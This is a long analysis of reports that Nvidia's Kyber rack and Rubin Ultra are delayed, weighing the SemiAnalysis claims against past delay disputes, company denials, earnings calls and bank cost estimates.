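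How long AMD's opening lasts depends on dates that none of the companies has fixed. If AMD ships Helios 500 at the end of 2027 and Nvidia ships Kyber in the middle of 2028, AMD would lead for about six months, but only if its domain is larger. A delay by AMD could eliminate that lead.

A delay to Kyber could also affect the generation after Rubin Ultra. The Decoder reported from GTC in March that Nvidia described the rack as the foundation for Feynman, its 2028 generation, with eight racks joined into a system of 1,152 GPUs. If engineers can't get the midplane right, Feynman could have the same problem, unless the new rack design that Nvidia reportedly described to investors avoids it.

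XTB's *Delays at Nvidia* (2026) argued that investors without a technical background were underestimating the report. It took the report as a sign that ordinary engineering limits were starting to hold back the growth of AI systems, and said a confirmed delay could seriously harm Nvidia's long-term plans. That seems too strong if the chips arrive on time and customers keep buying them in Oberon racks. The Next Web argued more narrowly that Nvidia's yearly schedule was reaching the limits of what its suppliers could manufacture, and the reported troubles with memory and packaging support this.

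### What the share price can and cannot show

Nvidia's shares dipped very slightly in premarket trading on Monday 6 July, and The Next Web wrote that they "barely moved". Those reports don't cover the rest of the week, when Nvidia was meeting investors in California.

A flat share price is poor evidence about the midplane. Investors may have disbelieved SemiAnalysis, but they may equally have believed its whole report and decided that Nvidia would earn as much from Oberon. SemiAnalysis's forecast for the coming months, which was well above Wall Street's, gave them reason to think so. Kyber's sales were at least a year away on any schedule, and Nvidia was already taking in more than $80 billion a quarter without it.

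## How have earlier delay reports and denials turned out?

Jordan Klein argued for ignoring the Kyber report, partly on the grounds that investors had heard many such stories about Nvidia before. DIGITIMES likewise described Huang's answer in Tokyo as part of a "running rebuttal of the rumor mill".

Four of the earlier disputes are old enough to check, three involving Nvidia and one involving AMD, whose Helios rack SemiAnalysis had expected to be late. Neither company made a statement in these disputes that turned out to be plainly false. But only one denial, about Rubin in 2025, directly contradicted the report and then clearly held up.

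### Blackwell in 2024

Nvidia unveiled Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, in March 2024. In May, Huang said that Blackwell had reached full production and that there would be "a lot of Blackwell revenue this year" (Wu and King, 2024, *Nvidia chip delays risk eroding its AI edge*).

On Friday 2 August, The Information reported that a design flaw would delay the chips by three months or more, with no big shipments until the first quarter of 2025. *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) attributes the report to two unnamed people who help produce the chip and its servers. That week, Nvidia had reportedly told Microsoft about a delay.

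Nvidia refused to comment on "rumors". Its spokesman said that demand for the older Hopper chips was very strong and that "broad Blackwell sampling has started", according to The Standard's *Nvidia says AI chip on track amid fears over flaws*. The company said Blackwell production was "on track to ramp in the second half".

Less than four weeks later, Nvidia disclosed a problem. In Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2024), filed on 28 August, Kress wrote, "We executed a change to the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yield." Yield is the share of chips that work. A mask is the patterned plate a factory uses to print one layer of a chip, so Nvidia had altered the chip itself. It had also written down the value of "low-yielding Blackwell material" it had already made. Kress said this write-down and a larger share of new products were the main reasons the company's adjusted gross margin fell from 78.9%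 to 75.7% in one quarter, a drop worth about $960 million.

In the same filing, Nvidia said the ramp would start in its fiscal fourth quarter, which began on 28 October, and forecast several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue for that quarter.

Huang played down the flaw at first. "There were no functional changes necessary," he told analysts that day (Oreskovic, 2024, *Nvidia blows past expectations with record Q2 earnings but shares fall*). He was franker in Copenhagen on 23 October. "We had a design flaw in Blackwell," he said, explaining that the chip worked but the flaw made the yield low, and "It was 100% Nvidia's fault" (Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee, 2024, *Nvidia's design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says*). Both remarks can be true, since a factory can make chips that work as designed but too few of them. He also credited TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, with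 helping the company "resume the manufacturing of Blackwell", which suggests manufacturing had stopped or slowed after Huang called it full production in May.

Nvidia's August statement was true, since the ramp began in November, within the second half of the year. Nvidia later reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the fiscal fourth quarter, more than it had forecast. But a product could be three months late and still meet a six-month window. The statement also left out the design flaw, which was the main news in The Information's report.

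Whether Blackwell was late depends on which promised date one uses. Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee wrote that Nvidia had first promised shipments in the second quarter. Oreskovic compared the new schedule with a promise to start in the second half and found that it fell near the end of that period. Nvidia shipped samples in its second quarter, so it clearly missed the earlier promise only if that promise referred to production chips.

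Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's partners had planned to deliver the 36-GPU rack at the end of that month and the 72-GPU rack in early November. Both dates slipped to January, then moved up to the first week of December. The Information's estimate of a three-month delay was about right for the 36-GPU rack when the schedule was at its worst, but too long by September. A delay report can be accurate when it comes out but miss the final date, because engineers keep working on the problem.

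### The Blackwell racks

The rack still had problems after Nvidia fixed the chip. In November 2024 The Information reported that Blackwell chips overheated in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, and that Nvidia had told suppliers to change the rack design several times without solving the problem. A spokesperson told Reuters that "engineering iterations are normal and expected", which SiliconANGLE (2024) described as downplaying the issue. The reply more or less conceded that engineers were still changing the design, so it was hardly a denial.

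TechPowerUp summarised a later report that the first racks to ship were overheating and had faulty connections between chips. Some customers with very large orders delayed them or considered older chips. Microsoft had planned to install racks with at least 50,000 Blackwell chips at a site in Phoenix, but OpenAI reportedly asked it for Hopper chips instead.

This is the closest precedent for the Kyber dispute, because Nvidia had already fixed the chip and the remaining problems were in the rack. It shows why investors shouldn't treat an assurance about a chip as an assurance about the rack. However, Nvidia did ship these racks despite their faults, whereas SemiAnalysis expects no Kyber racks to ship in 2027.

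### Rubin in August 2025

Fubon Research, part of a Taiwanese financial group, published the next major delay report in August 2025. Nenni quotes its analyst Sherman Shang in *Nvidia's Rubin, its next-gen GPU, faces possible delay due to redesign*: it was "very likely that Rubin will be delayed". Shang wrote that Nvidia had sent a first design to the factory in late June but was reworking it to compete better with AMD's MI450. Shang expected a second version in late September or October, too late to make many chips in 2026, and expected the redesign to raise the chip's power from 1,800 to about 2,000 watts.

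Wccftech took this to mean a delay of four to six months. An Nvidia spokesperson quickly called the report "incorrect" and said "Rubin is on track", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin AI GPUs not delayed*. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Denies Rubin Delay as AMD MI450 Spurs Redesign Speculation* (2025) reports that Nvidia gave the denial to Barron's and Seeking Alpha. According to Barchart, Nvidia still expected Rubin in the second half of 2026.

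Nvidia met that date. 日本時事新聞's *エヌビディア8〜10月期、売上高2倍の1158億ドル フアン氏辞任後初の決算* (2026), which covers results for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, reports that Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin. Shilov reported $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales for the quarter, which is hard to reconcile with Shang's prediction of limited volume.

The denial was therefore true about the schedule, but Shang may have been partly right about the redesign. Nvidia raised its memory requirements to keep up with AMD, and later rumours described a 2,300-watt version of the chip. "Incorrect" could have referred to the delay, the redesign or both.

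Some forecasts of volume did turn out too high, but apparently for another reason. TweakTown had last heard that 5.7 million Rubin GPUs would ship in 2026, or about 2.9 million packages if that figure counted dies, as Nvidia did at the time. Even KeyBanc's highest forecast for the year was lower, at 2 million GPUs. The bank cut that forecast in April because of memory, not a redesign of the GPU, by its own account.

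Nvidia's August 2025 statement about Rubin also came about a year before the product shipped. A spokesperson who calls a product on track is describing the current plan, and can be honest even if engineers find a serious fault a month later. The Rubin case is good evidence that Nvidia knew its schedule at the time, but weaker evidence that it can predict a schedule a year ahead.

### The dispute over HBM4 memory

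In a separate dispute over memory, TrendForce reported that suppliers would not reach volume production of HBM4 before the end of the first quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia refutes reports of HBM4 mass production delay* explains that Nvidia had demanded faster memory and that all three suppliers reportedly had to redesign their parts, which delayed them by at least a quarter. Nvidia had also chosen to keep selling Blackwell for longer.

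A spokesperson replied that Nvidia's suppliers were keeping to their original plan to ship production memory in "the second half of this year". It isn't clear whether this meant 2025 or 2026, because Tom's Hardware added the quotation on 13 January 2026 but its headline gives the date as the second half of 2025.

Both readings have problems. If the spokesperson meant 2025, the period was already over when the quotation appeared, so suppliers couldn't still have been on track for it. The same article says SK Hynix and Samsung began delivering engineering samples only in late 2025, and that those were too slow for Nvidia's new requirements. If the spokesperson meant 2026, Nvidia wasn't contradicting TrendForce, because the second half of 2026 comes after the end of the first quarter. The second half of 2026 would also have been late for a memory supplier to start, since Nvidia needs the memory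 well before it can ship a finished rack. The spokesperson may have confused the memory's date with Rubin's.

So the reply can't be judged true or false. It looks doubtful if it referred to 2025, but if it referred to 2026 it fits what happened, because Nvidia could not have shipped Vera Rubin that autumn without HBM4.

TrendForce's concern about memory had more support. Benzinga's *Nvidia Rubin GPU Faces Possible Delay As HBM4 Supply Falls Short* relayed a report in Taiwan's *Commercial Times* that HBM4 supply was below expectations and that Nvidia was starting fewer Rubin wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips. KeyBanc's lower forecasts in April and July pointed to the same bottleneck. Vera Rubin still shipped on schedule. TrendForce could also have been right about memory, because Nvidia had promised only "the second half," which left room for a component to slip by a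 quarter.

Nvidia may have less flexibility with Kyber than it had in the earlier case, when it could use memory from three suppliers and sell Blackwell Ultra while it waited. It can also sell Oberon racks in place of Kyber, but it can't ship a Kyber rack without the midplane.

### AMD's MI455X

The dispute with AMD matters most for judging SemiAnalysis, because SemiAnalysis made the original claim. Early in 2026 it wrote that AMD would make only engineering samples and low volumes of its Helios rack in the second half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays* (the MI455X is the rack's GPU) quotes SemiAnalysis as forecasting that "the mass production ramp and first production tokens" would come only by the second quarter of 2027. Production tokens are output for real users, not tests.

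Anush Elangovan, a corporate vice president in charge of software development at AMD, replied on X, "Well, your assessment is still wrong," and added, "On target for 2H 2026."

The two sides' claims were partly compatible. SemiAnalysis had predicted some production in the second half of 2026, so both dates would be right if AMD shipped a few racks that December. If Elangovan was disputing anything specific, it was presumably how many racks AMD would ship and when customers could use them, but he gave no figure for either.

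Tom's Hardware wondered whether UALink, a new type of link between GPUs, was behind the reported delay. Astera Labs, which develops connectivity products, had said that systems using UALink would ramp up in 2027. But the first Helios racks were due to run UALink's protocol over Ethernet, so Astera's date is weak evidence that they were delayed.

In July, The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) reported that AMD would begin shipping its Helios racks by the end of the third quarter. AMD had delivered some by early November. *AMD苏姿丰：Helios机架已落地五大AI巨头 第四季度将启动交付放量* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, says in its headline that the racks are in place at five AI giants. It also reports that Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told investors she expected deployments to rise significantly in the fourth quarter.

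AMD's date was therefore accurate, at least for first deliveries. SemiAnalysis's forecast looks too pessimistic, but that isn't settled. Su was describing what she expected by the end of December, and a significant rise from a few racks could still be a low volume. If any of those five customers serves users from Helios before the spring of 2027, SemiAnalysis will have been wrong about the first production tokens, but it could still be right that mass production came later.

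### SemiAnalysis's record on delays

SemiAnalysis did better on Blackwell. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) came out two days after The Information's report of 2 August, but says that SemiAnalysis had described the effect on volumes to paying clients on 22 July. It predicted that the problems would reduce volumes more than they would delay the first shipments. According to CRN's *Nvidia Delays Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs Due To Design Issues*, SemiAnalysis expected the first Blackwell GPUs in the fourth quarter, the same quarter Nvidia gave later in August.

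The technical explanation also proved fairly accurate. Blackwell was the first high-volume chip to use a TSMC packaging method that joins the dies through small silicon bridges. Packages built this way can warp, and rumours later described the same fault in Rubin. Patel and colleagues relayed rumours that Nvidia would have to redesign the bridges and the top metal layers of the die. Nvidia's mask change is consistent with new metal layers, since factories print those with masks. Huang admitted in Copenhagen that the design was at fault, though SemiAnalysis had partly blamed TSMC.

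SemiAnalysis was less reliable about which products Nvidia would sell. It wrote that Nvidia was effectively cancelling its eight-GPU B100 and B200 servers, apart from low initial volumes, and would replace them with a simpler chip called the B200A. But Nvidia kept selling eight-GPU B200 servers, and cloud companies including Amazon rented them out in 2025. The firm also reported overheating and leaks in the 72-GPU rack but judged most such issues minor. Later reports of hot racks and postponed orders suggest that it underestimated them.

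If the Kyber report follows the same pattern, SemiAnalysis's claim that the midplane is hard to make is more likely to be right than its claim that Nvidia has dropped NVL72x2 for good. Its 2028 date also deserves more caution than the engineering claim, because the Blackwell server dates moved and Helios reached customers early.

The Blackwell report also had support that the Kyber report lacks. In August 2024, The Information had its own sources, and Wu and King found people who described delays to two Blackwell products. In July 2026, almost every account of a Kyber delay traced back to SemiAnalysis's posts.

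### How the July 2026 wording compares

| Statement | Named the product | Called the report wrong | Gave a date | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia on Blackwell, August 2024 | yes | no | second half of 2024 | true but narrow |
| Nvidia on Blackwell racks, November 2024 | no | no | no | not really a denial |
| Nvidia on Rubin, August 2025 | yes | yes | no | true |
| Nvidia on HBM4, January 2026 | yes | no | second half of "this year" | unclear |
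| AMD on Helios, early 2026 | no | yes | second half of 2026 | true for first deliveries |
| Nvidia on its roadmap, July 2026 | no | no | no | not yet known |

In each of the four main disputes, the company either named the product or said the report was wrong. Nvidia's July 2026 statement, "Our roadmap is intact," did neither. The company had called an earlier report of a Rubin delay "incorrect," but it didn't use that word for Kyber. The most similar statement in the table is about the Blackwell racks, where the reported trouble turned out to be real.

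That resemblance is only a weak reason to believe SemiAnalysis, since different spokespeople write differently. But judging by the record, the July sentence is also weak evidence against SemiAnalysis. In the cases that can be checked, what the companies literally said proved much more accurate than what readers took it to imply, and what the July sentence literally says depends on which roadmap Nvidia meant.

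These cases are too few to give a reliable success rate for denials. With four main disputes, one different outcome would change the share of true denials by 25 percentage points. The disputes also aren't independent, since the Rubin and HBM4 disputes concern the same platform.

These cases are also unusual, because reporters wrote about them at the time and people remembered them. Many rumours never draw a public answer, and some products slip without anyone reporting it. People also rarely ask a company to deny good news. For example, Tom's Hardware's article on the MI455X also relayed a note from the investment bank Evercore ISI saying that Vera Rubin might be three to six months early and could ship by the end of June 2026. There is no sign that it shipped in volume by then, but the forecast never became a dispute.

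## What has Nvidia said about Rubin Ultra and its rack since July?

Nvidia held its first earnings call after the dispute on 26 August 2026. According to the official transcript, NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), nobody mentioned Kyber, NVL144 or NVL576. Rubin Ultra came up once, in an analyst's question, and Huang gave no date for it in his answer.

Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang was resigning. In *Nvidia releases quarterly earnings, suggests future plans after Jensen Huang's resignation*, Revell (2026) attributes the resignation to Huang's personal conduct. Kress had become interim chief executive by the next call, on 17 November, so she and whoever succeeds her are now responsible for Nvidia's commitments on Rubin Ultra.

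### The August call

Aaron Rakers, an analyst at Wells Fargo, asked the question. He cited the $40 billion that Nvidia hopes to earn per gigawatt of Vera Rubin, up from $25 billion with Grace Blackwell, and asked whether "Vera Rubin Ultra and so on" would raise that to $60 billion or $80 billion. Huang replied that after Vera Rubin "it's going to be higher", and that ideally Nvidia would fit an infinite amount of computing into a gigawatt.

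Huang's answer would hold for either rack. Kyber would fit more GPUs in the same floor space, but that alone wouldn't let a customer run more of them on a gigawatt of electricity. Nvidia could raise its sales per gigawatt by putting a better and more expensive chip in Oberon.

Huang also said, in answer to a question about Groq, that the vast majority of data centres would "just be Vera Rubin NVLink-72". Nvidia now sells Groq's specialised chips for generating text very quickly, and Huang meant that most customers wouldn't add them. He wasn't comparing Oberon with Kyber, so the remark doesn't show that Nvidia has decided to stay with 72 GPUs.

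Huang's account of building Nvidia's first 72-GPU racks is more relevant. He said the company had to reinvent its supply chain and rework its software, and that it was now on its third generation. That experience seems to have helped. The industry analyst Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the largest cloud companies got Vera Rubin into service in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. With Kyber, Nvidia and its customers would have to learn a new cabinet and a new power system. So Nvidia has a commercial reason to sell Rubin Ultra in Oberon first, even if it can make the midplane.

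Nvidia was much more specific about Vera Rubin, its 2026 platform. Kress said production shipments had begun earlier that month, which is within the third quarter on either reading of her May timetable. She also forecast that Vera Rubin would bring in about 20% of the next quarter's data-centre revenue, and it brought in 19%.

Nvidia also gave a revenue forecast for the full following fiscal year, which Huang said it had never done before. He wanted customers, shareholders and suppliers to have "the same set of information" because they were all committing so many resources. On the call, Nvidia gave no indication of when the 600-kilowatt racks would arrive, although customers are preparing buildings for them.

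Still, this silence is weak evidence that Kyber was late. Eight analysts asked questions, mostly about demand, supply and Nvidia's investments in AI labs, and none asked about a new rack. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley, who had reportedly written in July that Nvidia was replacing the original Kyber design, asked about the revenue forecast. Toshiya Hari closed the call by announcing Huang's keynote at Nvidia's Berlin conference on 21 October, a likelier occasion for presenting hardware.

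### The $41.6 million rack

Two weeks before the call, news sites reported that a Kyber rack would cost $41.6 million. The figure came from bank analysts, so it doesn't show that Nvidia was getting ready to sell the rack. cnBeta's *英伟达Kyber机柜显露真容 内存总量飙升至340.4TB 造价或高达4160万美元* (2026) credits research by Bank of America and UBS. MPAK's *Серверная ИИ-стойка Nvidia Стойка Kyber NVL144 будет иметь 340 ТБ памяти* (2026) credits only Bank of America.

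cnBeta describes the $41.6 million as what the rack would cost to build, which is hard to square with the other figures in the article. UBS put the cost of making an ordinary Rubin GPU, including its memory, at $9,247. Even if Rubin Ultra cost three times as much, 144 of them would come to about $4 million. UBS's figure for a Vera CPU with its memory is $20,059, so 144 of those would add $2.9 million. That would leave almost $35 million for the switches, boards, cooling and assembly.

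The figure makes more sense as a selling price. On the August call, Kress said Nvidia expected a gross margin of 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028. At that margin, a rack sold for $41.6 million would cost Nvidia $11 million to $12 million to make.

It also fits what Rakers suggested to Huang. At 600 kilowatts each, about 1,670 Kyber racks would use a gigawatt, and at $41.6 million each they would cost $69 billion. The actual cost would be lower because cooling and other equipment would use some of that gigawatt, though customers would pay extra for networking outside the racks.

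The analysts seem to have assumed a different chip from either version of Rubin Ultra described elsewhere. The rack in their estimate has 124.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, or 864 gigabytes for each GPU package:

| Rack | GPU packages | Memory per package | Total GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 288 GB | 20.7 TB |
| Kyber with the four-die Rubin Ultra of 2025 | 144 | 1 TB | 144 TB |
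| Kyber with the reported two-die Rubin Ultra | 144 | about 0.5 TB | about 72 TB |
| Kyber in the banks' estimate | 144 | 864 GB | 124.4 TB |

The estimate is closer to the four-die chip, which SemiAnalysis said Nvidia had cancelled, than to the two-die chip. If SemiAnalysis was right, the banks priced a rack with considerably more memory than Nvidia planned to sell. cnBeta mentions rumours that Nvidia might reduce the GPU memory to protect its margins.

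The number of CPUs is also unusual. According to UBS, all but $704 of a Vera CPU's cost is memory. The estimate's $2.8 million for CPU memory would therefore cover about 145 CPUs, which suggests one for every GPU, whereas the 2026 rack has one for every two GPUs.

Some details also appear to have been mixed up between the banks and the news sites. cnBeta compares Kyber's combined memory of 340.4 terabytes with 74.7 terabytes in the Blackwell Ultra generation. But 74.7 terabytes is what a Vera Rubin NVL72 would have, with 72 GPUs at 288 gigabytes each and 36 CPUs at 1.5 terabytes each.

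None of this indicates when Kyber will ship, because analysts need a price for the rack whether it is due in 2027 or 2028. At most, the estimate suggests that the banks still expected a 144-GPU Kyber a month after Moore's note, and even that depends on when they built their models.

MPAK wrote that Nvidia had postponed Kyber by a year but hadn't cancelled it, and that it was unclear whether the company would solve the midplane problem. The article links to the site's own story of 6 July, the day after SemiAnalysis's posts, so it isn't new evidence of a delay. The article also confuses Kyber with NVL576, describing the midplane as a board that joins eight Oberon racks.

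### When Rubin Ultra might bring in revenue

In July, KeyBanc's John Vinh forecast that Rubin Ultra would begin contributing late in 2027, one of the few forecasts with a date. He still expected most shipments to come from the Rubin platform, according to Benzinga, whose account doesn't mention racks. Nvidia could meet his forecast using only the Oberon rack, so it doesn't conflict with SemiAnalysis's date for Kyber.

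If Vinh is right, investors will probably have to wait until late February 2028 for confirmation. That is when Nvidia would normally report the last quarter of its fiscal 2028, which ends on 30 January 2028 and would include the first sales from November 2027.

Nvidia's revenue forecast for fiscal 2028 gives little information about Rubin Ultra. In August the company expected revenue to grow by about 70%, and in November it raised that to 75%. When Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon asked on the August call which products accounted for the increase over Nvidia's previous outlook, Huang mainly broke it down by type of customer. Kress later said that Nvidia's supply commitments were essential for Vera Rubin "today as well as all next year", which is consistent with Vinh's view that the 2026 platform will account for most of 2027's sales.

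Rubin Ultra could also be late without making much difference to that forecast. Wheatley reports that Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the current quarter, which would bring fiscal 2027 to a little over $420 billion. Growth of 75% would bring fiscal 2028 to about $740 billion. If Rubin Ultra earned $20 billion in its first quarter, as Vera Rubin did, that would be less than 3% of the total. Nvidia could probably replace most of that revenue by selling ordinary Vera Rubin racks if it had enough parts, so the higher forecast doesn't confirm a date for Rubin Ultra, let alone Kyber.

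One large order covers the period in dispute. Kress announced in August that Amazon's cloud business would deploy two million more GPUs between that quarter and the second quarter of fiscal 2029, which ends in July 2028. Some of those could be Rubin Ultra chips in Kyber racks under Nvidia's March roadmap, but SemiAnalysis's schedule puts Kyber's arrival in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, when the order would be almost complete. Kress mentioned Rubin and Vera in connection with the order but didn't say how many of the GPUs would be Rubin Ultra.

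### What Nvidia said in November

In Nvidia's results announcement of 17 November, Kress said that "our roadmap is on track". This is slightly stronger than July's "intact", because "on track" normally implies keeping to a schedule. But she didn't say which products she meant, and the roadmap could be on track even with a redesigned Kyber.

In the article on that day's earnings call, Kerravala writes that the roadmap is "set through Vera Rubin Ultra next year and Feynman in 2028". These are the same years as in March, so the chip's schedule doesn't appear to have changed, as Tu's sources in Taiwan had predicted.

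But Kerravala doesn't quote anyone for those dates, and could have taken them from the March roadmap. The article, which CBINEWS published in full in Chinese, doesn't mention Kyber or say which rack Rubin Ultra will use. Kyber may still have come up on the call, because Kerravala was writing mainly about how Nvidia would manage without Huang. Buyers were advised that nothing they had ordered or planned for the next 18 to 24 months had changed, but that advice was also about the change of leadership and isn't evidence of when Kyber will be delivered.

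Kress's explanation of how Nvidia allocates its systems suggests why those customers need one. According to CBINEWS, Nvidia first checks whether a customer's site has the land, power and building ready to use the equipment in the quarter it ships. A customer with an ordinary data centre can prepare for Oberon racks and fill the space with whichever chip is available. A customer that wants Kyber has to install 800-volt power and much heavier cooling for a particular quarter. If the rack is then delayed by a year, expensive equipment may sit idle, unless Nvidia's other racks can use the same power supply.

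Kress also said that co-packaged optics were in volume production. Kerravala describes a deployment by the cloud company Lambda, announced that week at the SC26 supercomputing conference, as the first proof of the technology at large scale. In June, SemiAnalysis had reportedly expected mass production to slip to 2028 or 2029. If that forecast covered all co-packaged optics, Kress contradicted it. But Kerravala reports her remark in a passage about networking, and Nvidia already had an optical networking switch in production in March, so SemiAnalysis could still be right about the optical NVLink switches that a high-volume NVL576 would need.

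Optical links are much harder to use for NVLink than for the ordinary network. In NVL576, a GPU that sent data evenly to all the others would send about seven eighths of it to other racks. If Rubin Ultra keeps Rubin's speeds, that is about 1.6 terabytes per second, eight times what the same GPU can send over the ordinary network. Nvidia could install fewer optical links and accept slower connections between racks, but customers would then lose part of the benefit of a larger domain. SemiAnalysis reportedly named two obstacles, attaching the optical parts reliably and cost. Making network switches in volume should help with the first, but it would help less with cost because Nvidia would still need many more links for each GPU.
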